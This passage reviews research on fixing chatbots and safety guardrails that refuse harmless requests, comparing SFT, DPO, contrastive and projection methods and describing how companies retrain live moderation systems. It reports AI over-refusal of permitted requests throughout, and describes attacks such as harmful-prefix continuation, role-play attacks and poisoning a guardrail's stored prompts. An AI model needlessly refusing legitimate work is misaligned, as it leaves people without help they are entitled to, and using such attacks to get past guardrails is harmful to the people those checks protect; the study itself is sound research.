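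DPO seems mostly to have undone the SFT. On a scale from 0 to 1, the language quality of responses to harmful requests rose from 0.02 to 0.24 after SFT and fell back to 0.02 after DPO. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model and the DPO model both wrote muddled text about the shop that neither refused nor helped. The automatic judge only rated responses as safe or unsafe, so such text counted as a refusal. When asked about a Hausa millet dish, both models answered in Chinese, while the SFT model at least answered in Hausa. The results would look much the same if the researchers had accidentally loaded the DPO adapter onto the original model instead of the SFT model.

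The figure of 11 percent also conflicts with the study's helpfulness scores. The judge rated each response to a harmless request as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with half a point for a partly helpful one. Since every response other than a refusal earns at least half a point, the DPO model's score of 25.5 percent means it refused or gave a non-answer in at least 49 percent of cases. The same calculation gives at least 64 percent for the SFT model and at least 49 percent for the original model.

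The pairs also gave DPO little to learn from. The corrected pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful response, which teaches nothing about when to answer a harmless request. SFT improved with more data, without any preference loss. When Lemofouet and colleagues added the 7,000 uncorrected examples, refusals of harmless requests fell from 40.5 to 24.5 percent.

Zbib and colleagues ran a larger test in Arabic, with 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful requests written by people. They trained each model by SFT on several mixes of ordinary instructions and refusals, then picked the model that refused the fewest harmless requests while still refusing about 90 percent of harmful ones. They then applied DPO, using 10,000 harmful prompts with a refusal as the preferred output and 10,000 harmless prompts with a helpful answer preferred and a refusal rejected. Each cell of the table gives the percentage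 of harmless requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Original | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | not measured |

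DPO lowered the refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests for three models and raised both for Llama. To see whether a model became better at telling the two kinds of request apart, we can compare it with a baseline that sends each request at random to the original model or the SFT model. For Qwen 7B, DPO refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and 13.7 percent of harmless ones, while a random mix with the same rate on harmless requests would refuse only about 82 percent of harmful ones. For Qwen 3B, the random mix would refuse 85 percent of harmful requests, almost the same as DPO. ALLaM's refusal rate fell by four points on harmful requests but barely changed on harmless ones. Llama's rates after DPO were close to those from an SFT-only run trained with twice the share of refusals, which refused 31.4 percent of harmless requests and 95.1 percent of harmful ones.

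The harmless pairs seem to have contributed little. Another version of the data replaced the refusal in each of these pairs with a second helpful answer, and this changed refusals of harmless requests by at most three points in any of the four models. Llama refused slightly more with the original pairs, which were meant to discourage refusals. The harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so the SFT models probably answered most of them already. DPO could then only make an unlikely refusal less likely.

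The mix of SFT data had a larger effect. In the four models that DPO was tested on, cutting refusals from 30 to 5 percent of the data lowered refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 13 points and of harmful ones by only 2 to 4, although the amount of training was not always equal. SFT halved the false refusals of Fanar, which started with the most, and also made it refuse more harmful requests. This is evidence that likelihood training can remove refusals a model already has.

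Small differences in this study may not be real. Each DPO result comes from a single run, and the automatic judge was right on 88.7 percent of the responses that people checked. DPO was also unstable. In two Llama runs with the same pairs of helpful answers, the model refused 29.5 and 74.8 percent of harmless requests.

The small Brazilian chat model *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* had the opposite problem during development, when it complied with almost every harmful request. Its developers tried DPO three times, twice on an earlier version. The first attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, and the third used about 28,000 pairs that other groups had published. Neither made the model safer. The second attempt looks better suited to DPO, since the rejected outputs were the model's own harmful responses. After the longer of its two runs, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly by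 DPO's own measure, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

The training record helps to explain this. With β at 0.1, the final reward margin of 1.03 means that the log-probability gap between refusal and compliance had widened by about 10. A reward margin has no upper limit, and this one still leaves a loss of about 0.3, although the developers call it perfect. Most of the widening came from refusals becoming more likely, as intended. They gained 8.5 in log-probability on average, which makes them about 5,000 times as likely. Over a refusal of 40 tokens, however, that is only 0.2 per token, which may not be enough to change the first word. The run was also short, at 153 steps, and its learning rate was a hundredth of the one Lu and colleagues used for SFT with adapters.

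SFT then succeeded with a mix of 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests, and 1,700 general examples. The share of harmful requests refused rose from at most 3 percent to 97.2 percent, and the final model refused 9.2 percent of harmless requests. An earlier mix with only 200 general examples had produced a model that refused half of the harmless test requests.

The developers then varied only the share of general examples in the mix. As that share rose from 10 to 50 percent, the refusal rate fell from 32.4 to 5.9 percent for harmless requests and from 100 to 87.5 percent for harmful ones. Both rates rose again when the share reached 60 percent. These figures are rough because the test used only 34 harmless and 16 harmful requests.

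The three studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. The Hausa result looks like a return to the original model, the Arabic results are mostly general shifts in how readily the model refuses, and the Manacá runs may have been too weak to change anything. None of the three studies ran DPO on harmless prompts that the model was known to refuse, so they do not directly test whether DPO can remove an entrenched refusal.

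### When the preferred response becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied how likelihood displacement, the drop in the preferred output's probability under DPO, affects safety training. In its simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to harmful requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refused most of the requests, so many pairs consisted of two refusals. Training the model on these pairs with DPO lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The model represented the two refusals in a pair so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful responses became more likely.

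Razin and colleagues prevented most of the damage by scoring each pair on the similarity of its two responses' hidden states and removing the pairs with the highest scores. The score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, but uses hidden states instead of gradients.

For a chatbot that refuses too much, the risk is reversed, because training with DPO on a pair of helpful answers to a harmless request could move probability from both answers to a refusal. This displacement may have happened in the Arabic study, where Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.0 to 28.3 percent when the harmless pairs were two helpful answers. But the refusals rose further when the rejected answer in the harmless pairs was a refusal, so displacement cannot be the whole explanation.

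Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO can teach refusal poorly even when a training pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful response. Their analysis treats each response as a single output with its own logit. As with a one-word verdict, DPO's gradient on the two logits shrinks as the gap between them widens, no matter which one has moved. At β = 0.5, which they used in their experiments, the gradient falls to 0.7 percent of its maximum once the gap has widened by 10. If nearly all of that widening comes from a fall in the harmful response's logit, DPO has almost stopped training on the pair while the refusal is still no more likely than before.

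Their alternative has a separate objective for each response. SFT raises the probability of the refusal, and a second term lowers the probability of the harmful response relative to a reference model. The SFT term keeps raising the refusal's probability until the refusal is likely, regardless of how the harmful response's probability changes.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, adding ordinary instructions in each case to preserve general ability. In one test, they supplied the first words of a harmful response and let the model continue. Llama gave a harmful answer in 54.7 percent of cases before training, 21.0 percent after DPO, 7.1 percent after SFT and 5.5 percent after the dual-objective method. SFT alone therefore achieved most of the dual-objective method's improvement over DPO. DPO also made the refusals in the training data less likely than they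 were in the original model, as the gradient analysis had suggested it might.

Their over-refusal figures are much less informative. On XSTest, they report refusal rates of 40.9 percent for the original Llama, 39.6 percent after SFT and 45.6 percent after DPO. A rate of 40.9 percent is impossible on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, where each prompt accounts for 0.4 percentage points. The rates fit the full set of 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe. On that set, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no harmless ones would score 44.4 percent, so a higher rate after DPO could mean more needless refusals, more justified ones, or both.

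The gradient argument also applies to correcting needless refusals, with the roles of the two responses swapped. DPO can make one particular refusal less likely and lose most of its gradient before the helpful answer becomes likely.

### Training on harmless lookalikes

Another explanation for entrenched refusals is that the training data lacked examples showing the model where to stop refusing. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmful request contains many harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the words "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. If these parts appear in the training data only alongside refusals, they can trigger refusals themselves.

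To find such triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to keep only its harmless content. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, Llama-3 refused all of these rewritten prompts, up from 3.6 percent. It refused fewer of them as GPT-4o reworded them to be less like the originals.

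Xue and colleagues then used 248 of the rewritten prompts, with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set. The table gives refusal rates in percent for a version of Llama-3 that others had modified to remove most of its refusals.

| Test requests | Before SFT | SFT with general instructions | SFT with matched prompts |
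|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: everyday requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless: lookalikes (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 14.3 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| Harmful: HEx-PHI | 15.5 | 100.0 | 97.9 |

Training on the 248 matched prompts prevented many more false refusals than training on the much larger general set, but led to a few more missed harms. Similarity to the harmful prompts mattered, as refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1 percent to between 55 and 60 percent with versions that GPT-4o had reworded more heavily. The pattern also held for reinforcement learning, where matched prompts reduced refusals of harmless lookalikes from 98.5 to 57.1 percent, but also reduced refusals on SORRY-Bench from 91.8 to 74.7 percent. Because the data had this effect under two quite different kinds of training,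 the effect is very unlikely to be specific to cross-entropy.

The size of the gain is less certain because the comparison model was unusually bad. It refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems despite training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, while the Arabic models refused 9 to 26 percent of harmless requests after training on a similar kind of mix. Xue and colleagues also write that their method brings false refusals below the starting level, but after SFT, false refusals were above that level in nine of ten comparisons. Because the models began with few refusals, these results are evidence about preventing over-refusal during safety training, not removing it afterwards.

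### Getting more from the same prompts

Simply adding lookalike prompts to the SFT data doesn't always stop a model from refusing them. Lu and colleagues added the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest to their usual mix of instructions and refusals. After three or four passes through the data, the three models still refused 16 to 26 percent of these same prompts.

This is some of the best evidence that SFT can leave refusals in place even on its own training examples. But the lookalikes made up only about 1 percent of the data, and the model saw each of them no more than four times. The other examples, especially the refusals, also influenced the same weights. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their count may include some helpful answers that contained a warning.

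Their own method, contrastive refinement, uses the same lookalikes in the extra stage before safety training. Its loss pushes the model's representations of them away from those of harmful prompts at a middle layer, most strongly where the two kinds are hardest to distinguish, and pulls prompts of the same kind together. The layers after that one stay frozen.

On OR-Bench, whose prompts were not in the training data, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after plain SFT, 53 percent when the SFT data included the XSTest prompts, and 71 percent after contrastive refinement. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 59, 59 and 85 percent. The share of safe responses to harmful requests stayed between 91 and 95 percent for both models. The same XSTest prompts had more effect in contrastive refinement than in SFT, which suggests that the objective matters as well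 as the data. However, contrastive refinement also used 500 additional harmful prompts and more training. It also reduced answer quality, with a judge model preferring its answers to those of plain SFT in only 46 percent of comparisons.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the case closest to an entrenched refusal. They took finished chat models that already refused many harmless requests and trained them on only 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, each with a suitable response.

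Their method rests on a difference between the gradients of these examples. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful prompts point in similar directions, and together they move the model strongly towards refusing. Chen, Hao and colleagues find the ten most important of these directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors. If the columns of V are these directions, each lookalike's gradient g becomes

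g̃ = g − V Vᵀ g.

This removes the part of g that lies along the refusal directions. The gradients from harmful and ordinary prompts stay as they are.

In two dimensions, let a lookalike's gradient be (3, 4) and the refusal direction be (1, 0). Removing the component along the refusal direction leaves (0, 4). A small step still reduces the loss on this prompt, but by 16 times the learning rate instead of 25. For a single example, projection therefore slows the correction. Any benefit has to come from less interference between learning to answer lookalikes and learning to refuse harmful requests.

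The full method adds a contrastive loss similar to that of Lu and colleagues. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of OR-Bench-Hard lookalikes that the model answered, then the percentage of harmful JailbreakBench requests that it handled safely.

| Model | Before | SFT | Projection only | Projection and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.5 / 96 | 66.0 / 96 | 72.0 / 95 | 77.0 / 96 |
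| Llama-2 13B | 20.0 / 96 | 59.0 / 97 | 70.0 / 97 | 73.0 / 97 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.3 / 90 | 58.1 / 96 | 66.0 / 96 | 70.1 / 97 |

Plain SFT corrected at least half of the false refusals in Llama-2 7B without making it less safe on this test. The model also improved on OKTest, a set of lookalike prompts from a source absent from the training data, where the share of prompts it answered rose from 76 to 92 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that likelihood training does not correct entrenched refusals. However, Gemma answered slightly fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts after SFT, though it improved on OKTest and two other sets.

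Projection alone added 6 to 11 points to SFT on OR-Bench-Hard, so how a model learns from its examples also matters. The study did not include DPO in its main comparison, but it did include contrastive refinement, which did less well here than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. Contrastive refinement beat SFT by 3 to 7 points on OR-Bench-Hard, but for Llama-2 13B it was worse than SFT on all four other sets of harmless prompts.

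These methods can only work if the model has some internal sign that a lookalike is harmless. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to separate harmful from ordinary prompts using the internal states of three chat models. The classifiers grouped needlessly refused prompts with the harmful ones, but their training data included no lookalikes, so they could not have learned the difference. Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted the internal states of Llama-2 7B and found that lookalikes and harmful prompts were visibly separate in a middle layer but overlapped more in later ones. The model therefore seems to have information that distinguishes them, but it makes little use of it.

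Some false refusals may also be less entrenched than they look. When Zhang and colleagues translated the internal states of Llama-3-8B into words, ordinary prompts produced words such as "sure" and harmful ones produced "sorry". Harmless prompts that the model refused produced a mixture of "sure" and "unfortunately", which is consistent with many of these refusals being close calls.

### Correcting a chatbot that refuses too much

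A developer should first measure how entrenched each refusal is by adding up the probabilities of all common refusal openings. Checking a single phrase is not enough, since a chatbot that rarely says "I cannot" may say "Sorry" instead. If the total is near one half, the refusal is unstable, and almost any further training may change it.

SFT is the natural thing to try first on the rest. The training set should pair prompts that this particular model refuses needlessly with complete, helpful answers. In Chen, Hao and colleagues' study, 100 lookalikes were enough for a large improvement, but they made up a fifth of the data. In Lu and colleagues' study, 250 lookalikes had little effect among 21,000 other examples. The developer should therefore repeat the lookalikes or give them more weight, and check whether the model still refuses them after training. If it does, the training was probably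 too weak.

Each lookalike should also have a harmful counterpart that has similar wording and a refusal as its target response. For the process question, this could be a request for help with killing a person. Without such counterparts, the model can learn to answer anything that contains the word "kill".

If false refusals remain, contrastive refinement or projection would be a reasonable next step, since both have improved on SFT with similar prompts. The case for DPO is weaker, but a developer who tries it can avoid the known problems. The rejected outputs should be refusals that the model currently writes, in several wordings, and an SFT term should keep raising the probability of the helpful answer. It is best to leave out pairs that contain two refusals or two helpful answers.

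The developer should compare how many harmless requests each version refuses when all versions refuse the same share of harmful ones. Someone also has to read a sample of the responses, because the Hausa models passed an automatic safety check with text that made no sense.

A guardrail that writes only a label largely avoids these problems with DPO, but it can rely on the word "kill" just as a chatbot does, so it needs the same matched prompts.

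## How guardrails in use are corrected

Companies correct guardrails while customers are using them, often changing the data, training and rules at the same time. Their reports can show that a procedure is practical and whether older abilities get worse over time, but they rarely show which loss function caused an improvement. Two Chinese companies, the security firm Sangfor and the video platform Kuaishou, have described how they retrain live systems. Evidence on corrections that don't change the model's weights comes mostly from simulations and offline tests.

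### Retraining from the base model

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automatic cycle that Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guardrail, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A round begins when security staff confirm that the guardrail mishandles a new form of attack, such as harmful requests in classical Chinese, or a kind of harm it was not trained on, such as help with gambling. The staff supply at least 30 examples, from which larger language models write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, every harmless example covers the same topic as the harmful ones. Matched data of this kind reduced needless refusals in chatbots.

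The deployed guardrail then classifies each new example eight times. An example counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones, which help the model retain what it already does well. It limits the easy examples to half the number of hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles better, and to a quarter for the other label. The process question would count as hard, but so would an unstable case that the guardrail got wrong once in eight tries.

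Sangfor then trains a fresh copy of the base model by SFT on the data retained from all rounds, so training never has to reverse a margin of −7 that earlier fine-tuning created. The error could still return if the base model itself associates "kill" with danger.

The next step depends on the new model's F1:

- Below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. After a second failure, people take over.
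- At 95 or above, Sangfor deploys the model if F1 has fallen by no more than 5 points on every earlier threat.
- In all other cases, the model gets a round of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, on all the accumulated data.

The GRPO stage penalises missed harms more than false alarms and gives the most weight to examples the model still gets wrong. This weighting may do little for severe errors, because all eight rollouts would usually be wrong and their verdicts would provide no training signal. Standard GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group, which would cancel most of the extra weight unless Sangfor changed that step.

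Ming and colleagues tested the choice of examples on two threats. The table gives F1 for each version.

| New examples in training | Gambling | Role-play attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 52.4 | 84.1 |
| Hard examples only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard and easy, more easy ones for the weaker label | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard and easy, more easy ones for the stronger label | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |

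Training only on hard examples was clearly worse. On gambling, the resulting guardrail raised false alarms on 8.8 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5 percent for Sangfor's chosen mix. The reported role-play F1 of 89.4 is probably a mistake, because it equals the reported percentage of harmful prompts caught and does not fit the false-alarm rate. Those two rates imply an F1 of about 94, which is still below the other mixes. A developer who trains a guardrail only on its own errors could therefore expect new errors elsewhere.

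Four of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed only SFT. In the gambling round, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 42.6 to 98.9 percent, so cross-entropy training on suitable data can correct a large blind spot. It is unclear whether the original misses were confident errors. GRPO raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play attacks, but the comparison models received no extra training in place of GRPO, so more SFT might have helped as much. After the role-play round, GRPO had also improved results on all four earlier threats, while F1 on a type of attack not yet in the training data fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

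This report's main strength is its repeated measurements. F1 on classical Chinese was 96.7 in the first updated version and 96.2 five versions later, and F1 on XSTest rose from 79.7 to 82.7 over the six rounds. But Sangfor's 5-point limit applies to each round separately, so small losses could add up. The system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that has few training texts and in which the data-writing models were weak. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

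### DPO on a video platform's mistakes

Kuaishou uses DPO in KuaiMod, a live moderation system that Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *VLM as Policy*. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters examines a video's frames, text and user comments, writes an analysis and assigns a category. After training the model with SFT on 24,562 videos, the developers sampled several of its outputs for each training video and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. They call this "mistake-oriented DPO". A video that the model got wrong every time would produce no pair this way, but the developers also added pairs from faulty training analyses that they had corrected.

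On 1,000 test videos, accuracy was 87.4 percent without DPO and 92.4 percent with it. The published rates imply that false alarms fell from 45 to 11 and missed violations from 81 to 65, so most of the gain was on harmless videos. Removing the step-by-step structure from the training data lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, about as much as leaving out DPO. As with the staged research models, the DPO version also had more training than the version without it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

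Once KuaiMod was live, the developers began updating it daily with a few hundred examples. They look for videos on which the model and users disagree, such as a video that the model passed but many users reported. Human reviewers decide the correct label. If the model was wrong, its output becomes the rejected analysis in a preference pair, and a larger model writes the preferred one. Pairs can therefore be made even for errors that the model always makes. If the model was right, the larger model explains why the video may upset people without breaking the rules.

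In an online experiment, KuaiMod reduced the rate at which users reported videos by 24.3 percent in one part of the platform and 19.0 percent in another. The experiment tested the whole system, which removed violating videos from promotion, so it did not isolate the effect of the daily DPO updates. Wrongly removing harmless videos could also reduce reports.

### Written rules instead of new weights

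Some operators correct a guardrail by changing the text it works from. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Uber that checks messages against written lists of allowed and forbidden kinds of request. In "shadow mode", the guardrail classifies real traffic without blocking anything, and developers add legitimate requests that the allowlist had missed. In a programming assistant, this would reveal the error on the process question before it affected users. The developers could then allow questions about stopping software and remove any conflict with a forbidden-list entry about killing. *Case as Judge* (2026) similarly proposes that operators update a library of past cases and leave the models unchanged.

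Adding guidance to a guardrail's prompt can have side effects. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested a guardrail on 1,500 examples based on a live moderation service that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. For each request, the system retrieved ten relevant pieces of past guidance and added them to the prompt. The guardrail then assigned 82.1 percent of examples to exactly the right category, up from 46.7 percent, but false alarms on harmless examples also rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 percent. A short summary of the guidance, the same for every request, raised accuracy only to 69.4 percent but reduced false alarms to 5.2 percent. The summary might be the better choice for a guardrail that over-refuses.

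Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, create rules automatically from errors that users report. At the end of each day, a language model turns the new reports into at most three general rules. Where similar cases have different labels, the system adds narrower rules to mark the boundary. It uses a general rule only after enough evidence has accumulated. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, the condition is

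Q₀.₀₅[ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) ] ≥ 0.55,

where Q₀.₀₅ is the fifth percentile of the distribution, a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. Without contradictions, the estimate is 0.549 after four supporting reports and 0.607 after five, so a rule needs five. A single report about the process question should therefore not be enough to change other verdicts.

The counting method weakens this protection because a new rule's initial support includes every report from that day with the same correct label, whatever its topic. For example, after five unrelated false alarms and no missed harms, a rule based only on the process question could start with five supporting reports.

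Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments on privacy and agent-safety benchmarks. Average F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.962 while the guardrail's weights stayed fixed. With 20 percent of the reported labels flipped, F1 was 0.917 with the evidence requirement and 0.854 without it. The simulation was easier than real use because LiSA received a report of every error at the end of each day. In practice, someone who gets a harmful request past a guardrail has little reason to report it. The flips were also random, whereas real users may repeat the same mistake, and that kind of label noise is harder to handle.

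### Checking verdicts before retraining

A guardrail's internal state can be used to detect errors that its confidence scores miss. *Regime-Conditional Verification* trains one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, and reverses a verdict when the probe estimates that it is more likely wrong than right. On one dataset, the probes caught 70 percent of the unsafe responses that Llama Guard 3 had missed, though false alarms rose from 4.9 to 8.0 percent. Probes that used only the classifier's output probability caught 22 percent. The researchers explain that the classifier tends to label missed harms "safe" with high confidence, so its scores are a poor guide to whether those verdicts are wrong.

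They also simulated changes in traffic by adding new categories of harm to recorded conversations. When a monitor raised an alarm, the system retrained the probes on 300 newly labelled examples. If the new probes fell short, it tried again with more labels, up to a total of four attempts. The operator would fine-tune the classifier only if every attempt failed. New probes met the standard in 79 of 100 episodes, but the standard allowed recall, the share of harmful cases caught, to fall by up to 5 points. Recall rose in only 44 of those 79 episodes, so many of the alarms led to little improvement.

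The researchers ran the fine-tuning step for one episode, with five random seeds. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's recall by 6.3 points on average, but also raised false alarms from 4.7 to 7.5 percent. Retraining the probes then cut false alarms to about 3 percent but lost some of the gain in recall. On a larger test set, the original classifier with new probes also met the standard, so this episode does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

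An outside model can also check verdicts when an operator has no access to a guardrail's internal state. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains such a model on labelled development data to estimate whether each verdict is right. Its estimates were useful for ranking verdicts by risk but less reliable for measuring overall accuracy on new kinds of data. This kind of check might send the process question to a stronger guardrail, even though the original verdict had 99.91 percent confidence.

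### Moving the threshold

The simplest correction is to change the probability of "unsafe" above which a guardrail flags a prompt. An operator would have to raise this threshold from 50 percent to just above 99.91 percent to let the process question through. This would raise the required lead of the "unsafe" logit over the "safe" logit from 0 to 7.

Suppose this lead has a normal distribution on harmful prompts, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. The guardrail then misses 2.3 percent of them at a threshold of 0 and 63 percent at a threshold of 7. If the guardrail flags an unstable case with a lead of only 0.5, the operator could move the threshold just past 0.5, and misses would rise to only 3.3 percent. If harmful prompts containing "kill" also score 7, as in the earlier two-feature example, no threshold can let the process question through and still block them.

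Resetting the threshold helps when a model update shifts the scores of many prompts together. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this on public models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Their guardrail was a linear probe on a language model's internal state, with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts. They replaced the language model with a later version and kept the probe and threshold. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one fell only from 91.7 to 91.1 percent. After another update, the probe caught 36.5 percent of harmful prompts, down from 73.8 percent.

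Shire and Kim then recalculated the threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts. This brought false alarms back to about 1 percent in all nine cases they tested, without new labels, but it did not always restore detection. After the update that had raised false alarms to 15.12 percent, the probe with the reset threshold caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts, down from 39.6 percent before the update. With the same update and reset, detection on a second dataset fell from 71.3 to 62.6 percent. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset guardrail caught less than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

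A threshold set this way produces false alarms on the highest-scoring 1 percent of harmless prompts. If the process question is among them, the guardrail will still block it after the reset.
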